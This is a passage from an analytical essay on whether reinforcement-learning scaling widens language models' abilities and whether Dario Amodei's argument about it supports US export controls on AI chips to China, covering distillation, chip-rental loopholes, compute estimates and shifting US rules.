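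Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training would change their result. One of their programming models had only 832 steps of RL, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Khatri and colleagues describe another 2025 project, ProRL, which trained a small model for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks and reported solutions beyond the base model's abilities. Later experiments suggest that the choice of problems matters as well as the length of training. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained small models on artificial problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. RL did not widen the range of such problems that the models could solve. But after RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which they could solve only occasionally, the models improved at those problems and at harder ones. They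 learned little from problems far beyond their abilities.

Results for AI agents, which use tools over several steps, support the same conclusion but are modest. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested an agent on 100 questions that required two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. Within 64 attempts per question, the base model solved 77 and the RL-trained version solved 81. *KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect for another search agent, which did better in two attempts after RL than its base model did in sixteen, though sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model could never have succeeded. In a single model, Cheng and colleagues found that RL raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51% on a planning task that the base model rarely solved, but lowered it on AIME.

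RL can therefore add abilities at the edge of what a model can already do. As the model improves, a company can train it on harder problems. The Tsinghua result describes short training on familiar maths and programming problems well, but it doesn't show that larger and more varied RL programmes have the same limit.

### Tasks that a computer cannot check

In January 2025 Amodei limited his claim to tasks with objectively measurable results. By February 2026 he told Patel that models already showed "substantial generalization" from tasks that can be checked to tasks that can't. He compared RL with the early history of pretraining. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and generalised much better. He argued that RL had begun with maths contests, moved on to programming and was now spreading to many other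 tasks. Patel asked why companies were paying for training tasks that teach a model to use particular office programs if it would soon learn such things by itself. Amodei answered that the aim was variety, not coverage of every skill. He still had a little doubt about work such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

Amodei gave no measurements, and the published evidence is mixed. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tests one model improved while the other got worse. This shows that narrow training doesn't transfer reliably. It is weaker evidence about Amodei's claim, because he was describing training on a wide range of tasks and because many of the other tests also had answers that a computer could check.

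AI's mathematical results in 2026 go far beyond anything in these experiments. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Progress in reasoning did not stall after Ord's essay. But the companies have not disclosed how they trained these models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the progress came from RL and how much from better pretraining, more inference or, in Alpöge's case, a mathematician's guidance.

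These results also come from a field where work is unusually easy to check. Alpöge's proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The proofs are equally consistent with their view and Amodei's.

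His argument about competition could hold despite such a gap. Programming is largely checkable and companies pay a great deal for it, so AI companies would have reason to keep increasing RL budgets even if models never got better at writing novels or planning space missions as a result. The gap would be a bigger problem for his forecast of "a country of geniuses in a data center", which depends on models that are also good at work nobody can score automatically.

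## Whether the argument supports export controls on chips

Amodei called his account of AI scaling a preamble to the subject of chips. He argued that DeepSeek made R1 while companies were still spending little on RL, so R1 does not show that chips have stopped mattering. Companies would keep putting their efficiency gains into larger models until they had AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things. He expected this to take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, most likely in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have that many chips. China could not make or smuggle in enough good ones by then, so it would get them only if the US failed to stop the sales. He concluded that export controls would determine whether both the US and China have such AI, a "bipolar" world, or only the US and its allies do, a "unipolar" one.

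He concluded from this that R1 is no reason to lift the controls. He also drew the much stronger conclusion that well-enforced controls are "the most important determinant" of which world comes about.

The evidence for the modest conclusion is good. R1's reasoning training took 147,000 chip-hours, which the 50,000 chips DeepSeek reportedly owned could supply in about three hours. Controls that leave a company with tens of thousands of chips can't prevent a project that small, and Amodei told ChinaTalk that they were never designed to. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. In *DeepSeek's Lesson* (RAND, 2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim add that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, named the embargo on high-end chips as the company's main constraint.

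None of this shows that the controls were working, because DeepSeek could probably have made R1 with or without them. Amodei nevertheless wrote that DeepSeek's releases made controls "even more existentially important". He told ChinaTalk the new fact was that China had a company able to build models near the frontier. That is a reasonable argument for controls, but it rests on the skill of DeepSeek's engineers, not on the RL scaling curve.

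### Whether catching up became harder

The strong conclusion holds only if the period of easy catch-up ends. Amodei wrote that several companies could make good reasoning models, but that this would "rapidly cease to be true".

DeepSeek's researchers gave Amodei some support in their December 2025 report on V3.2. They wrote that the gap between closed and open models was widening, partly because open developers spent too little compute after pretraining. This is useful evidence because DeepSeek has no interest in defending export controls. But the researchers were also introducing a model with a larger RL budget, so they had a reason to stress the problem it was meant to solve.

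In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K3, which ranked above most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). Anthropic had already conceded in May, in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, that Chinese labs were "not far behind" on model intelligence. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the lag at several months or more. At the end of November the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, put the American lead at nine months, up from a range of three to six months. Catching up became more expensive, but these rough judgements agree that Chinese companies are behind and still competing.

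A lag of less than a year is roughly what Amodei's figures imply. Suppose that compute multipliers are worth 4x a year, as he guessed, and that training compute also grows fourfold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for leading models. Together they raise the effective compute behind a new model 16-fold a year. A company with k times less compute than the leader, the same methods and the same rate of growth would then reach the leader's present level after

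t = ln(k) / ln(16) years

| Compute disadvantage (k) | Lag |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months |
| 4 | 6 months |
| 10 | 10 months |
| 25 | 14 months |

Each halving of a company's compute sets it back by three months, so even severe controls would give the US a lead of only about a year, much less than the term "unipolar world" suggests. Amodei answers that a short lead could grow, because AI systems can help make better AI systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI systems had begun to do this and that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer. If this speeds up the leaders more than their followers, the lag will be longer than the table shows.

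### Catching up by distillation

Distillation lets a company catch up with fewer chips. RL is wasteful when a model rarely succeeds. If one attempt in a hundred is right, the company has to generate a hundred attempts to get one good example. If it distils a stronger model instead, it can get a correct solution with a single request.

Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of distilling Claude in breach of its rules. In September 2026 three US agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies used distillation, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

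Defenders of the controls can reply that distillation alone never puts a follower ahead. American companies can also make distillation harder, and Amodei told ChinaTalk that some hide their models' chains of thought partly for this reason. But chip controls do nothing to stop distillation. The Decoder reported in *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* that Anthropic named distillation, smuggled chips and foreign data centres as reasons Chinese labs were still close to the frontier. If distillation accounts for much of that closeness, access to American models may matter as much as access to American chips.

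Anthropic's later claims about chips are more careful than the essay's. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the Senate, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. That wording is compatible with larger factors outside the government's control, such as the talent of Chinese engineers. Amodei called the controls "a major contributor" to America's lead in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026).

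### How many chips China has

China is much further behind in chips than in models. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. An analysis that Anthropic cites gives about the same ratio for 2026 and projects that it will double in 2027.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. It finds that the site has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and forecasts that it will stay far behind until at least 2028. A lack of buildings or electricity does not explain the gap. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24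 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China, compared with 56 in the US.

These comparisons overstate China's disadvantage, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips. Amodei's claim about smuggling is plausible. He argued that even $10B of trade is hard to hide, and a million chips would cost about $20B at the price he assumed for DeepSeek's chips, roughly $20,000 each. But a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one abroad, as TechSpot explained in *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). The Russian trade site ServerNews, in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), cited an October report that put this rented capacity at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

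That is the scale Amodei said China could reach only if controls failed. Many companies share the capacity and use much of it to serve customers, so it isn't equivalent to one company having millions of chips. Still, the essay discussed smuggling but not renting. When ChinaTalk raised the subject, Amodei said renting worried him less because the US could cut off a rented chip instantly, though the company would keep any model it had already trained. He thought the US would eventually have to stop the practice, at least at scale.

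Some critics argue that controls help China in the long run. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) warned that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use compute more efficiently. Lin and Heim replied that American companies also work hard on efficiency and can apply any gain to more chips. A shortage of chips also limits how many experiments a company can run. They wrote that if scarcity produced better research, small start-ups would lead the field.

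Nvidia argues that every chip it can't sell in China creates demand for Huawei. Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but considered this almost irrelevant because he thought the critical period would end by 2030 at the latest. In November 2026, Parekh described Huawei as increasingly central to China's AI. But Huawei still makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and each chip performs worse. Somala and Bye think the export controls make Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030.

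Amodei's reply to Nvidia is thus right if powerful AI arrives on his schedule. In June 2026 he wrote that powerful AI was likely if scaling continued for "only a year or two longer", which moves his date from 2026–2027 to 2027–2028. If the date keeps moving later, a policy that holds China back until 2030 and gives Huawei a protected market in the meantime will look less attractive.

### Why chips for running models matter more

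RL changes which chips matter because it alternates between generating attempts and updating the model. To generate text, a chip has to reread the model's parameters from memory for every token, so memory speed is usually the limit. Updating the model handles many tokens at once and depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic.

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the US banned the H800. By RAND's figures it does arithmetic 6.7 times slower than an H100. But its memory is about 1.2 times as fast, by Nvidia's specifications. If an H100 would spend a share g of a job on generating text, and memory speed alone limits that part, an H20 takes this many times as long:

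T = g / 1.2 + 6.7 · (1 − g)

| Share of time spent generating (g) | Time on an H20 (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 (close to pretraining) | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 1.1 |

This is the best case for the H20, though a chip that generates many attempts at once can also reach its arithmetic limit. Still, the pattern explains why a chip that is poor for pretraining can be useful for RL, where generating attempts is a large part of the work. A company can also use H20s to generate attempts and keep a smaller number of stronger chips for the updates. Amodei suggested to ChinaTalk that DeepSeek might have done this for R1, although DeepSeek later reported using H800s for R1-Zero.

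He recommended banning the H20 for this reason. Lin and Heim made the same recommendation and pointed to an inconsistency in the rules. In December 2024 the US had restricted exports of the fast memory that AI chips need, yet Nvidia could still sell China H20s with that memory built in.

If Ord is right that more RL compute brings small and shrinking gains, chips matter less for training than Amodei thought. A Chinese company with a tenth of the RL compute would end up with only a slightly weaker model. But Ord also expects most further gains to come from longer chains of thought, which take more chip time whenever a model answers. Even if two countries had equally good models, the one with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many copies or let each copy think for ten times as long. Amodei has described powerful AI as a country of 10 million geniuses in a data centre, and a tenth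 of the chips would run only a million of them.

In *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, a reader objected that China could steal the first such models almost immediately. The discussion also includes the reply that China would probably lack the chips to run them at a competitive scale.

This is a better argument for controls than the one about training, but it also has limits. If running costs keep falling as fast as Epoch AI estimates, a country with a tenth of the chips could use any given ability as widely as its rival had a year or so earlier. Some dangerous uses, such as designing a single weapon, may also need few copies of a model.

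### How US rules changed

The US has both loosened and tightened its controls since the essay. In April 2025 the government began to require licences for H20 exports to China, which halted sales, but in July it told Nvidia that it would grant the licences. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which does arithmetic as fast as an H100 and has faster memory, so it suits both training and running models. In January 2026 Amodei called this "crazy" and likened it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*, 2026). In June he asked the US to expand and tighten the controls and coordinate them with its allies. Officials were still working to approve H200 sales in the autumn, and the head of the export-control bureau had pressed staff to go faster, according to The Information's *U.S.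 Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But on 16 November the Commerce Department moved to restrict renting, with a rule that requires licences for advanced chips sent to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that the rule took effect on 19 November, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a delay of 90 days.

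The US has never implemented the export controls Amodei asked for, so a small gap between American and Chinese models in 2026 doesn't prove that strict controls would fail. If the gap is larger in 2027, it will be hard to attribute the increase to controls alone, because American companies are also restricting distillation.

### Anthropic's interests and the risk of a race

Anthropic competes with the companies that these controls would weaken. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily, 2026), an article from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, dismissed Amodei's position on those grounds. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the American critic Karpf (2026) raised a related concern about Amodei's proposals to slow AI development, noting that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to go public. Amodei has also denied that Anthropic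 lobbied for a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities*).

Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong. Lin and Heim reached similar conclusions at a research institute that sells no AI models, and outsiders can check the chip figures. That interest matters more for claims that only Anthropic can check, such as those about the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the company's unpublished RL curves, and how much Chinese labs have gained from distilling Claude.

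Critics also worry that trying to stay ahead will make a dangerous race worse. Amodei told ChinaTalk that controls would do the opposite. If the US were two years ahead, it could spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe, whereas two evenly matched countries would have no time to spare. This argument depends on the size of the lead, since a six-month delay would reduce Parekh's figure of nine months to three.

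Such a lead also requires China to accept second place, and there is little sign that it will. The DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote in a blog post, translated by Zhang (2026) in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, that he had no choice but to join a "cruel arms race" and especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about export controls but thinks such adversarial language makes good outcomes less likely.

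In February 2025 Amodei was sceptical that the US and China could cooperate on AI safety without much stronger evidence of danger. By September 2026 he thought slowing AI down worldwide would require China's cooperation, but he still warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what such cooperation could look like from Beijing's side if the US also restricts China's access to chips. That November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again called for coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", and welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Those steps suggest the two governments can cooperate on something small while the chip dispute continues. An agreement to slow down would require much more of China, which would have to accept limits on its AI while the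 US kept its advantage in chips.
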